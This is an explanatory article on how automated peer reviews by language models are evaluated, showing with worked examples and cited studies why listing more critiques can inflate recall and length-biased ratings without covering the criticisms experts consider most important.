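# Why more critiques need not mean a better review: volume and coverage in automated evaluation of text

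## Critiques, reference points and coverage

In automated review, a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads a text and reports what is wrong with it. The text is usually a research paper, and the output looks like a referee's report, with a summary, some strengths and a list of weaknesses. A critique is one distinct criticism of one aspect of the text. Volume is the number of critiques a reviewer, human or model, lists for one text.

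Models tend to list many critiques. *PRAIB* (Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues, 2026) compared model and human reviews of papers from two machine learning conferences, and four of the five models listed more weaknesses per paper than the human reviewers did. But the number depends partly on how people choose to run the model. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) used models that were told to stop at five critiques per paper, and their reviews contained fewer critiques than the human ones, which averaged 8.8. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (Wu, 2026) ran ten simulated reviewers in parallel on each paper and collected an average of 94 comments per paper, many of them near-duplicates.

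A long list of critiques is therefore easy to get, but it may not contain the criticisms that experts would most want the author to hear. Researchers measure whether it does using scores from research on search engines.

### Where models review text

The largest deployment so far took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 edition of a major AI conference. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review and at least two human ones. The AI reviews included no scores and did not replace any human reviewers. NeurIPS, another large AI conference, designed an experiment for its 2026 round that randomly assigns reviewers, for each paper, to work alone or with a language model on the review website.

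Authors also use models before they submit their work. Companies such as Refine, IsItCredible and QED Science sell them referee-like feedback, and two computer science conferences, STOC and ICML, piloted a Google tool of this kind in 2026. Wu's ten simulated reviewers are part of an open-source program with the same purpose.

Outside the conferences, *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) compares models' evaluations of working papers in economics and social science with reviews from The Unjournal, an organisation that pays experts to review policy-relevant research in public. *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes a similar exercise at GiveWell, which studies charities and directs donations to them. GiveWell asked models to criticise its work on six grantmaking areas, including malaria nets and water chlorination. It instructed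 the model to generate 20 to 30 possible critiques and keep the best 15. Staff then spent about an hour on each report picking out the critiques worth pursuing.

That hour is one reason to evaluate such reviews. A fluent list of fifteen objections looks thorough whether or not the objections are sound, and somebody has to check each one against the text. Another reason is that users' impressions are mixed. In a survey after the AAAI-26 pilot, respondents rated the AI reviews as more thorough than the human ones, but also as more likely to overemphasise minor issues. Of the committee members who answered, 49.4% agreed that the AI review overlooked points a human would probably have caught. By contrast, *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports that blind judges, both AI models and former journal editors, preferred a newer model's reviews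 to those of well-paid human experts, though an overall preference does not show which problems each review found.

Many earlier evaluations checked whether the model gave a paper the same score as the human reviewers, or the same recommendation to accept or reject. Kim and colleagues object that these human verdicts are themselves unreliable. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees, and one committee rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. The more basic problem is that two reviews can both recommend rejection and have no criticism in common, which an evaluator can see only by comparing them criticism by criticism.

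### From two reviews to a score

*The Critique of Critique* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early version of the four-step procedure for critiques of chatbot answers. Studies of peer review use much the same outline.

The evaluator splits each review into separate critiques. Kim and colleagues did this by hand for the human reviews, following the bullet points and the "First" and "Second" that reviewers use to mark off their points. Żurawicki and colleagues used a small language model, because models often pack several critiques into one bullet and humans mix praise and complaint in a single sentence, which simple text-processing rules can't handle. The size of the unit varies between studies. Sun and colleagues split text into "atomic information units", the smallest pieces of information that make sense alone, so one criticism with its reasons can yield several units. The same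 count in two studies may therefore represent different amounts of criticism.

A reference point is one criticism on the list that an evaluator uses to score a reviewer. The list usually comes from human reviews of the same text. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) pools every weakness that a paper's human reviewers raised. The Unjournal's managers condense the experts' comments into a shorter list and label each entry "Necessary", "Optional but important" or "Unsure". A list can also be made without human reviews. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, which fixed the list in advance. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4 write the reference critiques.

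A pooled list counts a complaint about a typo and a complaint about a broken experiment as one reference point each. Labels such as "Necessary" help identify the priority points, which are the reference points that experts marked as essential or highly significant. Kim and colleagues use ratings for a similar purpose. Their experts judged whether each critique was correct, how significant it was and whether it had enough evidence, and the resulting benchmark scores models only against human critiques that did well on all three. Even a careful list is incomplete, because experts disagree and overlook things. Klotzbücher and colleagues therefore call their human critiques a noisy reference signal rather than the truth about the paper.

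A match is a judgement that a critique and a reference point make the same criticism. Kim and colleagues have the most exact rule, which divides a critique into its target (the part of the paper at issue), the criticism itself, and the evidence. Two critiques match if they share the target and the criticism, even if their evidence differs. If one reviewer writes that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another that its colours are hard to tell apart, the critiques do not match, because they share a target but make different criticisms.

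Every critique has to be compared with every reference point, so the number of comparisons grows quickly. Kim and colleagues had 65,704 pairs, which they gave to a judge model, a language model that classifies two critiques as matching or not. They first checked it on 164 pairs labelled by people, and it agreed with the human labels on 92.7% of them. Other studies have the judge model rate similarity and set a threshold for a match. Wu's threshold is 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, which includes what Wu calls a partial match, where the model's comment takes "a related angle" on the human one. Klotzbücher and colleagues set theirs at 30%. Under rules like these, the two remarks about Figure 2 might well count as a match, and the same level of coverage is easier to reach than under Kim and colleagues' rule.

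**Computing the scores.** Once the matches are in, three fractions follow.

- Recall = reference points matched by at least one critique ÷ all reference points
- Precision = good critiques ÷ all critiques the reviewer listed
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is also called coverage. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average is. For example, a reviewer with recall of 0.9 and precision of 0.1 has an F1 of 0.18, while the ordinary average would be 0.5.

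Recall counts reference points and precision counts critiques, so their numerators can differ. Wu points out that several critiques may match the same reference point. If a model writes three differently worded critiques about the same missing control group, they count as one matched point for recall and three good critiques for precision.

### What counts as a good critique

Researchers define "good" differently in the formula for precision. Wu counts a critique as good if it matches a reference point and calls every other critique a false alarm. Klotzbücher and colleagues also require a match in their formal definition. Sun and colleagues count a critique's units as good if they are factually right, while Kim and colleagues require a critique to be correct, significant and well supported. Neither of the last two tests requires a human reviewer to have made the same point.

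The two readings of precision differ in how they treat a critique that matches none of the reference points. Such a critique may be wrong or trivial, or it may be a sound objection that the human reviewers missed. It lowers matching precision either way. Validity precision requires a human or model judge to decide whether the critique is right, which is slower and needs expertise. The two readings are easy to conflate. *Results*, an online supplement to the Unjournal comparison, defines precision as the share of the model's issues that match a human concern, but later explains it as the share that are "substantive rather than generic or spurious". The same page does warn that a low score need not mean the critiques are irrelevant, because an individual evaluator may have raised a point that the managers left off the condensed list.

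### An example with eight reference points

In an invented example, a paper claims that a job-training programme raises wages. Experts have drawn up 8 reference points, of which 3 are priority points: the trainees started with more schooling than the comparison group, a third of the trainees dropped out before the final survey, and the wage figures rely on people's memory of what they earned. The other 5 are minor, such as an unlabelled axis and a missing citation.

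A human reviewer lists 6 critiques, which match all 3 priority points and 1 of the smaller ones. A model lists 18, which match 1 priority point (the dropouts) and 4 of the smaller ones. No two critiques in the same list match the same point.

| | Human | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Critiques listed | 6 | 18 |
| Recall | 4/8 = 0.50 | 5/8 = 0.63 |
| Precision (share that match) | 4/6 = 0.67 | 5/18 = 0.28 |
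| F1 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Priority points matched | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The model produces more critiques and has higher recall, but the human reviewer has higher precision and F1. The human review would also save the author from publishing a claim that the comparison group cannot support.

Suppose an expert checks the unmatched critiques and finds that 10 of the model's 13 are valid, as is 1 of the human's 2, and that all the matched critiques are valid too. Validity precision is then 15/18 for the model and 5/6 for the human, both 0.83. F1 becomes 0.71 for the model and 0.63 for the human, so the ranking reverses although neither list has changed. The bottom row of the table is the same under both readings. Plain recall, precision and F1 give the unlabelled axis the same weight as the dropouts, and none of them reflects that the model missed two of the three most important criticisms.

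### Longer, broader and more important

When people call one list of critiques more complete than another, they may mean one of three things. They may mean that it is longer, which we can check by counting. They may mean that it covers more, which requires a reference list and a rule for matching critiques to it. Or they may mean that it covers more of what matters, which also requires an expert to mark the important reference points.

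None of these follows from another. The model's list in the example is longer and covers more, but it covers less of what matters. A list can also grow without covering anything new if the extra critiques repeat earlier ones or match no reference point. Żurawicki and colleagues likewise write that higher volume "does not necessarily imply" that models attend to the points human experts prioritise. They add that higher volume can look like deeper engagement with the paper, which is probably why the inference is tempting.

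Counting critiques takes almost no effort, matching them to reference points takes some labour or a validated judge model, and ranking the reference points by importance takes expert time. Experts also often disagree about importance. When two of Kim and colleagues' scientists rated the same critique on a three-level scale of significance, they chose the same level about 60% of the time. A study that reports recall over a list of reference points not labelled by importance has measured breadth, but readers cannot tell from that figure alone how many of the priority points the reviewer found.

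## How the length of a list affects coverage scores

Adding a critique to a list can raise the list's recall but never lower it, because a reference point that has been matched stays matched whatever else the reviewer adds. Recall therefore favours long lists, and basic probability shows by how much and for which reference points.

### The chance of hitting a reference point

Suppose that each critique has probability p of matching one particular reference point. Suppose also that the critiques are independent, so that one critique's success or failure doesn't change the odds for the next. One critique misses with probability 1 − p, and k critiques all miss with probability (1 − p)^k. So:

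- Chance that at least one of k critiques matches the point = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, used the same formula to predict how many of a program's usability problems a group of people would find. Their unit was a test user or expert evaluator rather than a single critique. Across 11 studies, one person had on average a 31% chance of finding a given problem, but the figure was 12% in one study and 58% in another, so there is no standard value of p.

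The table compares an easy minor point (p = 0.10) with a hard priority point (p = 0.02).

| Critiques listed | Easy minor point | Hard priority point |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 47% | 11% |
| 18 | 85% | 30% |
| 94 | over 99% | 85% |

Tripling the list from 6 to 18 adds 38 percentage points for the easy point and 19 for the hard one. If the job-training paper's five minor points are all easy in this sense and its three priority points all hard, expected recall rises from 34% to 65%, and more than three quarters of the extra matches are minor points. The hard point needs 94 critiques to reach the 85% that the easy one reaches with 18. (Wu's simulated reviewers averaged that many per paper, repeats included.)

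If each critique has probability p of matching a given point, the next critique after k others adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of a match. This gain shrinks much faster for the easy point than for the hard one, and from the twentieth critique onwards each addition helps more with the hard point. Very long lists therefore do reach hard points, but slowly, and whoever checks them has a great deal to read.

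Planning with an average is also risky when some points are easy to find and others are hard. The eight points have an average p of 0.07, and with that value the formula predicts 73% recall at 18 critiques rather than 65%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes the same effect in models that attempt mathematics problems many times. The chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially for each problem, but the average of that chance across problems falls far more slowly because of the hardest problems.

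### Are the important points the hard ones?

The table is based on the assumption that priority points are harder to match, and the evidence for that is poor. Nielsen and Landauer cite two earlier studies in which people found severe usability problems more often than mild ones, slightly more often in one and much more in the other. The research firm MeasuringU reports that a 1994 attempt to replicate the second result found practically no correlation between severity and frequency (r = 0.06).

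In reviews of research papers, important criticisms seem, if anything, easier for models to match. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, found that GPT-4's feedback on papers in Nature-family journals matched 11% of the comments raised by one human reviewer, 21% of those raised by two and 32% of those raised by three or more. Several reviewers may raise the same flaw because it is important, but they may equally do so because it is obvious. Expert ratings measure importance more directly. In Kim and colleagues' data, a single model matched 36.3% of the human critiques that experts rated correct, significant and well supported, compared with 26.9% of all human critiques.

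Plain recall can still be misleading when the priority points are easy to find. Going from 6 to 18 critiques helps most with points whose p is near 0.09. An obvious flaw with p = 0.25 already has an 82% chance of being matched by six critiques, so twelve more can add only 17 percentage points. Recall may then rise steeply while the list gains few priority points, because the short list already had most of them. In usability testing, *Why and when five test users aren't enough* similarly concludes that the formula holds for simple counts of problems but can badly mislead once their frequency and severity matter.

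### Critiques that repeat one another

The formula counts independent critiques, so a list of 18 that makes nine criticisms twice each counts as nine. Its chance of covering the easy point is 61% instead of 85%, and its chance of covering the hard point is 17% instead of 30%.

Kim and colleagues estimate that two critiques make the same criticism in 13.5% of pairs from one model's review, 6.0% of pairs from one human's review, and 20.9% of pairs from two different models. Adding a second model's critiques to a list may therefore introduce more repeats than letting the first model continue. However, these models stopped at five critiques and might have repeated themselves more in a longer list.

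Critiques can also be correlated without being duplicates. A model that has misunderstood a paper's comparison group is likely to miss the problem with it in all 18 critiques. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analyse this kind of correlation for models that answer one question many times. If the outcomes of any two attempts have correlation ρ, then n attempts measure the model's success rate as precisely as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent attempts would. With ρ = 0.1, 18 attempts give the same precision as 6.7 independent ones, and no number of attempts gives more precision than 10 independent ones.

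The effective length of 6.7 can't simply be put into the hit formula, because Bay and Yearick's expression is exact for averages, whereas coverage requires only one success. For coverage, they prove more generally that positive correlation always keeps it below 1 − (1 − p)^n. How far below depends on how p varies. Suppose the easy point's p averages 0.10 but varies between reviews along a beta distribution (a standard curve for uncertain probabilities) with ρ = 0.1. Then at least one of 18 critiques matches the point 65% of the time, the same rate as for ten independent critiques. Using 6.7 in the hit formula would give 50%.

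In Kim and colleagues' data, one model matched 26.9% of the human critiques, and three models together matched 46.3%. If the three were independent and each had the same 26.9% chance of matching every critique, they would together match about 61%. Some of the gap must come from similarities between the models, and some from human critiques that are hard for any model to match.

Assuming independence can also underestimate the chance of covering a point, because a reviewer may deliberately make each critique about something new. The chance can then be as high as k × p. For the hard point and 18 critiques, that maximum is 36%, compared with 30% if the critiques are independent and 2% if they are all the same.

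### What added critiques do to precision and F1

Precision falls when the added critiques match reference points less often than those already on the list, but F1 can still rise. If every match is with a different reference point, F1 is 2m/(k + R), where m is the number of matched points, k the number of critiques and R the number of reference points. Adding one critique that has probability q of matching a new point changes the expected F1 to 2(m + q)/(k + R + 1). This is higher than before whenever q is greater than m/(k + R), which is half the current F1.

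Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove the general version of this rule. It makes comparing reviewers awkward, because a weaker list can improve its score with weaker additions. In the job-training example, an extra critique raises the model's F1 of 0.38 on average if it has more than a 19% chance of matching something new, but the human's F1 of 0.57 only if that chance is above 29%. Since F1 cannot exceed 1, the threshold never exceeds 50%, even for an excellent reviewer.

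Lipton and colleagues also show that a system that cannot tell right candidate answers from wrong ones maximises its expected F1 by submitting all of them. Similarly, a reviewer with 30 possible critiques and no sense of which ones matter would get the highest expected F1 by listing all 30, as long as no two would match the same point.

F1 eventually stops rising because few unmatched points are left. With the five easy and three hard points from above, expected F1 is 0.38 at 6 critiques, peaks at 0.42 with 11 and drops to 0.32 by 30. This assumes the evaluator counts each matched reference point only once. If every matching critique counts as good, including repeats, precision stays at 56% at any list length, and F1 goes from 0.42 at 6 critiques to 0.60 at 18 and keeps rising. So whether F1 penalizes long lists at all can depend on how a study treats duplicates.

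### Matches that happen by accident

Everything so far assumes that the judge model recognises matches perfectly. Suppose instead that it wrongly declares a match in a fraction f of the pairs that do not match. A reference point that the reviewer missed then has k chances to pick up a false match. It escapes all of them with probability (1 − f)^k, so:

- Chance that a missed point counts as covered = 1 − (1 − f)^k

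The judge model in Kim and colleagues' study correctly rejected 96.8% of non-matching pairs (its specificity), so f is 3.2%. At that rate, a missed point has a 15% chance of accidental credit when the list has 5 critiques and a 44% chance when it has 18. A reviewer whose 18 critiques had nothing to do with the reference points would still have an expected recall of 44%. Restricting the score to priority points doesn't prevent this, because a missed priority point can be falsely matched in the same way as a missed typo.

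These percentages are rough because the 3.2% comes from only 3 errors in 94 pairs. The true f could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, so the chance of accidental credit at 18 critiques could be anywhere from 17% to 82%.

False matches are also unlikely to be independent. A vague reference point such as "more experiments needed" can attract many of them while a precise one attracts none. When errors cluster like this, fewer points receive accidental credit for the same average f. With 18 critiques, the share of points that receive it could range from 3.2%, if the errors all fall on the same points, to 58%, if no point receives more than one. *The Price of Scale in Proactive Memory Recall* (2026) offers a distant comparison from models that search stored memories. As the store grew from 8 memories to 2,048, one judge model's false alarm rate rose from 0.3% to 4%, whereas independent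 errors would have raised it above 50%. However, a search step limits what that judge reads, so critique matching may do worse.

The value of f also varies between pairs. In *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026), a benchmark for linking company records, a common text-matching method falsely matched 3% to 5% of pairs that looked alike but no random pairs. In peer review, the look-alikes are different criticisms of the same figure or method. They made up 29% of the non-matching pairs on which Kim and colleagues tested their judge, but only about 16% of the non-matching human–model pairs in the full data. The real average f may therefore be below 3.2%. Looser matching rules, such as Wu's, would presumably raise it.

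Liang and colleagues tested for accidental matches by swapping GPT-4's feedback between papers from the same journal and subject category. The share of its comments that matched an individual human reviewer's fell from 30.85% to 0.43%. For papers from ICLR, a machine learning conference, it fell from 39.23% to 3.91%. These drops are good evidence that generic comments and careless matching did not produce most of the overlap. The test probably understates false matches, though, because critiques of two different papers are rarely as similar as two critiques of the same figure.

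Having several judge models vote helps less than one would hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge the logical relation between sentences and found that their errors overlapped so much that the panel was only as informative as about two independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

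### Correcting for the judge's errors

Epidemiologists have the same problem with imperfect medical tests. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), the paper by Rogan and Gladen that gave the standard correction its name, calls the frequency of positive tests a bad estimate of how common a disease is. The observed rate combines true positives with false ones:

- Observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

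Sensitivity here is the share of real matches that the judge recognises. Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen formula:

- True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Kim and colleagues' judge, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, declared 7.5% of human–model pairs to be matches. The formula gives a corrected rate of (0.075 + 0.968 − 1) ÷ (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or 5.1%. This implies that about two in five of the declared matches were false, but the formula cannot identify which ones.

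The correction is only as good as the error rates used in it. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, correct an HIV rate of 5.3% to 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mostly because only 32 people were available to estimate the test's specificity. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where one specificity estimate rested on three labels, three of four corrected rates were below zero. The 95% interval around Kim and colleagues' 5.1% runs from 0.3% to 9.0%. The error rates measured on the test pairs must also hold for the pairs being corrected. Kim and colleagues had no human–human pairs in their test set and acknowledge that they had to assume the judge was equally accurate on them.

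A subtler mistake is to apply the formula at the wrong level. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judge models that monitor customer-service agents, warns against using a sensitivity measured on whole patterns of failure to correct a rate for single turns of a conversation. The same error is easy to make with recall, which is calculated over reference points, because the judge's specificity is measured on pairs.

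Suppose the recall figures in the job-training example, 63% for the model's 18 critiques and 50% for the human's 6, were averages over many such papers, scored by a judge with Kim and colleagues' error rates. Using the pair-level rates directly in the correction formula raises the model's recall to 71%. But the judge compares each reference point with every critique, so a point the list missed avoids a false match with probability (1 − f)^k, where f is the false-match rate per pair and k is the number of critiques. That probability is only 56% for the longer list and 82% for the shorter one. Using these probabilities as the specificities, and assuming one real match for each point truly covered, gives a corrected recall of about 38% for the model and 45% for the human, so the model's lead in this example came from the larger number of comparisons.

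### When a longer list finds more

More volume improves coverage when the new critiques are accurate and concern problems that the list has not yet reached. When Kim and colleagues raised the maximum for one model, GPT-5.4, from 5 critiques per paper to 15, the average list grew from 3.60 critiques to 7.35 and recall rose from 26.6% to 42.3%. They measured recall only against human critiques that had passed all three expert ratings, so the gain did not come from typos. The share of the model's own critiques that met the same standard also rose slightly, from 93.8% to 95.5%.

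The rise is slightly smaller than the hit formula predicts. A single p that reproduces the first recall figure would give 47% at the longer length, and uneven difficulty or some repetition would explain the difference. Accidental matches cannot account for the whole gain, because if the false-match rate were 3.2% and errors were independent, true recall would still have risen from roughly 17% to 27%. The model used only about half of its new allowance, which may be why its precision held up.

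Critiquing more parts of a paper raises the coverage score only if the reference list includes points about those parts. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) compared model reviews written for ICLR 2027 with human reviews from 2021 to 2024. All 200 model reviews criticised something in the appendix, and their criticisms continued past page 30, where human reviewers raised almost none. Critiques of those later pages may well be right, but they would match almost nothing in a reference list written by humans.

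## Experiments on whether longer reviews are judged better

Matching critiques to reference points is laborious, so many evaluators instead show the whole review to an editor, another researcher or a judge model and ask how good it is, sometimes including how well it covers the paper. A randomized trial at NeurIPS 2022 showed that such ratings depend on a review's length as well as its findings, so they can't simply replace recall.

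### Ten padded reviews

In *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) chose ten papers submitted to the conference, picked one review of each at random and wrote a longer version by hand, taking care to add nothing useful. They began text boxes with a sentence that repeated the box's heading, pasted in the paper's abstract, repeated the summary under strengths and weaknesses, and wrote out the multiple-choice parts of the review form in prose. The mean length rose from 268 to 755 words.

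The 458 evaluators had all worked on other papers at the same conference, 334 as reviewers and 124 as meta-reviewers, who oversee the reviews of many papers. None had seen the original reviews. Each evaluator received one paper close to their own field and, at random, either the original or the padded version of its review. They were not told that the experiment was about length. They scored the review from 1 to 7 and rated their agreement with four statements, including "The review covers all the required aspects."

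The padded reviews scored nearly half a point higher. (In a later summary for the Peer Review Congress, Goldberg and colleagues give means of 4.29 and 3.73, a gap of 0.56.) To test the difference they used a statistic called τ (tau). For each paper, they paired every score for the padded version with every score for the original and counted how often the padded version came out ahead:

- τ = (pairs in which the padded version scored higher + half of the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

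About 23 people rated each version, which gives over 500 pairs per paper. Because both scores in a pair are for the same review, differences in quality between the ten reviews can't affect the result. If length made no difference, τ would be 0.5, but it was 0.64, with p below 0.0001. One way to get 0.64 is for the padded version to win 54% of the pairs, lose 26% and tie the other 20%. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this is a shift of about half a standard deviation. Many evaluators still scored the padded version lower than someone else scored the original, but the bias is large enough to matter when an evaluator compares two kinds of reviewer. If model reviews were three times as long as human ones and scored half a point higher on this scale, padding alone could account for the difference.

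Evaluators agreed more with all four statements when the review was padded, including the statement about coverage. The padded review makes the same criticisms as the original, so its recall is the same against any reference list, and its coverage rating should not have risen. The evaluators had the paper in front of them, so they could in principle have checked the coverage.

The trial tests length, though, not volume, meaning the number of distinct critiques. A test of volume would have to add new critiques, for example by adding a dozen accurate remarks about axis labels and citations to the human review in the job-training example. We can't tell from Goldberg and colleagues' result whether evaluators would reward those remarks more than they rewarded filler, because the remarks are new, or find them petty and mark the review down.

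This result also comes from people who saw only one version. Someone who saw both side by side would probably have noticed that one was the other plus a pasted abstract. The padded reviews were still only 600 to 850 words long, so it is unclear whether the bias keeps growing at several thousand words or whether readers become irritated instead.

Goldberg and colleagues cite a survey at CVPR 2012, a computer vision conference, in which authors rated longer reviews as slightly more helpful. Some of those reviews may have been longer because they contained more substance, so the survey could not separate the effect of substance from that of padding.

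### Judge models and the correction for length

Judge models have shown the same preference for length, mostly in work on chatbots. By 2024 the problem was familiar enough for AlpacaEval, a public ranking in which a judge model compares pairs of chatbot answers, to introduce a statistical correction. In simplified form, the correction assumes that two things drive the judge's choice between answers A and B:

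- Log-odds that the judge prefers A = difference in quality + β × difference in length

The researcher estimates β from many comparisons, sets the difference in length to zero and calculates how often A would then have won.

For reviews, this correction removes credit for some real coverage along with the filler, because eighteen critiques take more words than six. The corrected figure estimates which review would win at equal length, which helps detect padding but doesn't show which review found more problems.

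Surface features other than length can also sway a judge model. King and Worthington cite Laurito and colleagues (2025), who showed that models can prefer text written by other models. In August 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* scored AI reviews with a judge model and measured their overlap with human concerns. The reviews were detailed and broadened the range of criticisms, but some of the criticism was generic and the evidence for it was uneven. The paper concludes that aggregate quality scores alone can overestimate how good such reviews are.

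### Paid experts against Claude

King and Worthington's comparison, published in October 2026, has the most lopsided result in this literature. The judges ranked the AI review above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area of reviewing.

King and Worthington took their human reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on faculty members' drafts before they go to a journal. They used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, which gave them 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews. The service asks reviewers to read the entire paper, be comprehensive and write at least one and a half to two pages, so these reviews were less hurried than the referee reports that models are usually compared with. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the review they had received as high or very high quality.

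In *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript under two conditions. In one, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the other, it had a specially written prompt and web search, which it used an average of 12.4 times per review. GPT-5.5, a model from a different company, judged the reviews. It first identified which of seven areas were relevant to the paper. The areas were theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. GPT-5.5 then ranked the two reviews overall and within each relevant area, and scored each from 0 to 10.

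Judge models sometimes favour whichever text comes first, so GPT-5.5 judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if the model preferred it both times. GPT-5.5 left almost no pairs undecided, whereas a judge choosing at random would leave about half.

| Judge | What the judge read | AI review preferred |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The two reviews | 132 of 134 pairs, 2 undecided |
| GPT-5.5 | The two reviews and the manuscript | At least 132 of 134 pairs |
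| Three former journal editors | The two reviews | 26 of 30 judgments |

The first row follows the paper's main text. As EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) points out, one of the paper's figures appears to show 134 wins out of 134, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. This hardly affects the conclusion, but the size of the editors' sample matters more because, according to Dolan, their 30 judgments cover only ten pairs of reviews.

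Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that the AI reviews kept their advantage when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when the human reviews were rewritten in an AI style. A length bias of the size Goldberg and colleagues measured at NeurIPS would also have been too small to explain that advantage. Suppose that the editors had this bias and that every AI review was nearly three times as long as its human counterpart. Padding alone would then give the longer review odds of 0.64 to 0.36, or 1.8 to 1, but the editors favoured the AI reviews by 26 to 4, or 6.5 to 1. Dividing the editors' odds by the odds from padding leaves 3.7 to 1, a win rate of 79%. This calculation is rough, because a bias measured in people who saw one review each may be stronger or weaker in people who compare two.

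Reviews of equal length can still contain different numbers of critiques. A thousand words can hold six developed objections or eighteen short ones, and a judge might prefer the review with eighteen because it touches on more topics. King and Worthington provide indirect evidence on the number of critiques. They checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts and made 1,039 assessments for the AI reviews written without tools and 956 for the human reviews. If the audit included all 134 pairs, that is about 7.8 per AI review and 7.1 per human review, which doesn't suggest a large gap in volume. But a critique may not correspond to a single claim about the manuscript, and the audit may have sampled the claims or limited their number.

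In the audit's main result, reported by EconoTimes, 57 assessments of AI reviews (5.5%) found a claim that the manuscript contradicted, compared with 152 assessments of human reviews (15.9%). This is good evidence that the AI reviews did not win by confidently making things up. But the rates don't measure precision in either of the senses used for critiques, because unverifiable claims did not count as errors and a true claim can still be trivial.

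### Objections to the judges

The comparison drew criticism within days for how the reviews were judged. In the blog post *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Li (2026) argues that AI models think alike, so one model's approval of another's review is weak evidence. Li also argues that the editors had not read the manuscripts as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would, and so could not assess the scientific depth of the reviews. EconoTimes reports that the editors had not read the manuscripts at all.

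For the first objection, Li cites an ICML position paper, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, by Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026). They measured how similar reviews were by comparing their embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and wording. Across 60 ICLR papers, the average similarity between reviews of the same paper was 0.811 for human reviews and 0.882 for AI reviews. The gap was larger for reviews of different papers, which ought to have little in common. Human reviews averaged 0.470, compared with 0.553 for Claude's reviews and 0.646 for reviews by GPT-5.1.

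This is partly because the models ask stock questions. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in the human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. The difference between AI and human reviews grew when Baumann and colleagues looked only at weaknesses and questions, so the similarity within papers did not come only from boilerplate in the summaries. However, embeddings mix wording with content, so two reviews can have similar embeddings without making the same criticisms.

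In another experiment, on style, Baumann and colleagues had a model rewrite papers to raise their scores without improving the science. AI reviewers scored the rewritten versions 0.45 points higher on average.

Both experiments test models that review papers, not models that judge reviews, so they can't show that GPT-5.5 was wrong to prefer Claude's. The paper's most relevant finding is probably that AI reviewers' scores for papers had a correlation of 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human scores. If models also agree with one another about what matters in a paper more than they agree with people, choosing a judge from another company removes less of the problem than it seems to. For example, Claude might list missing robustness checks where a human expert would criticize the comparison group, and GPT-5.5 might share Claude's priorities.

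King and Worthington anticipated some of this criticism. Their style rewrite tests whether the judge just likes AI prose, and the check with the manuscript tests whether it was rewarding criticisms that merely sounded plausible. Neither test would show whether the judge and the AI reviewer share priorities. The editors' verdict is the better reply, because 26 of 30 judgments came out the same way without a model as judge. Li's second objection remains, and a larger panel of editors would not answer it unless they also read the papers.

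Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, relays further complaints from researchers who had read the appendix. A language model chose the dimensions of comparison, and although King and Worthington had experts look at them, they did not measure how closely the model's choices matched those people would have made. The editors also appear not to have been specialists in the papers' subjects. Erz still credits King and Worthington with many robustness checks and considers models excellent at reviewing.

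Li argues that a long review that misses the core scientific issues is worse than a short one, especially at journals where authors must answer every comment. Li has seen a model produce more than 30 bullet points on a single paper. Li would rather ask the people who have to use the reviews, and interprets the surveys, which are mixed, as showing that authors and reviewers generally do not prefer the AI reviews.

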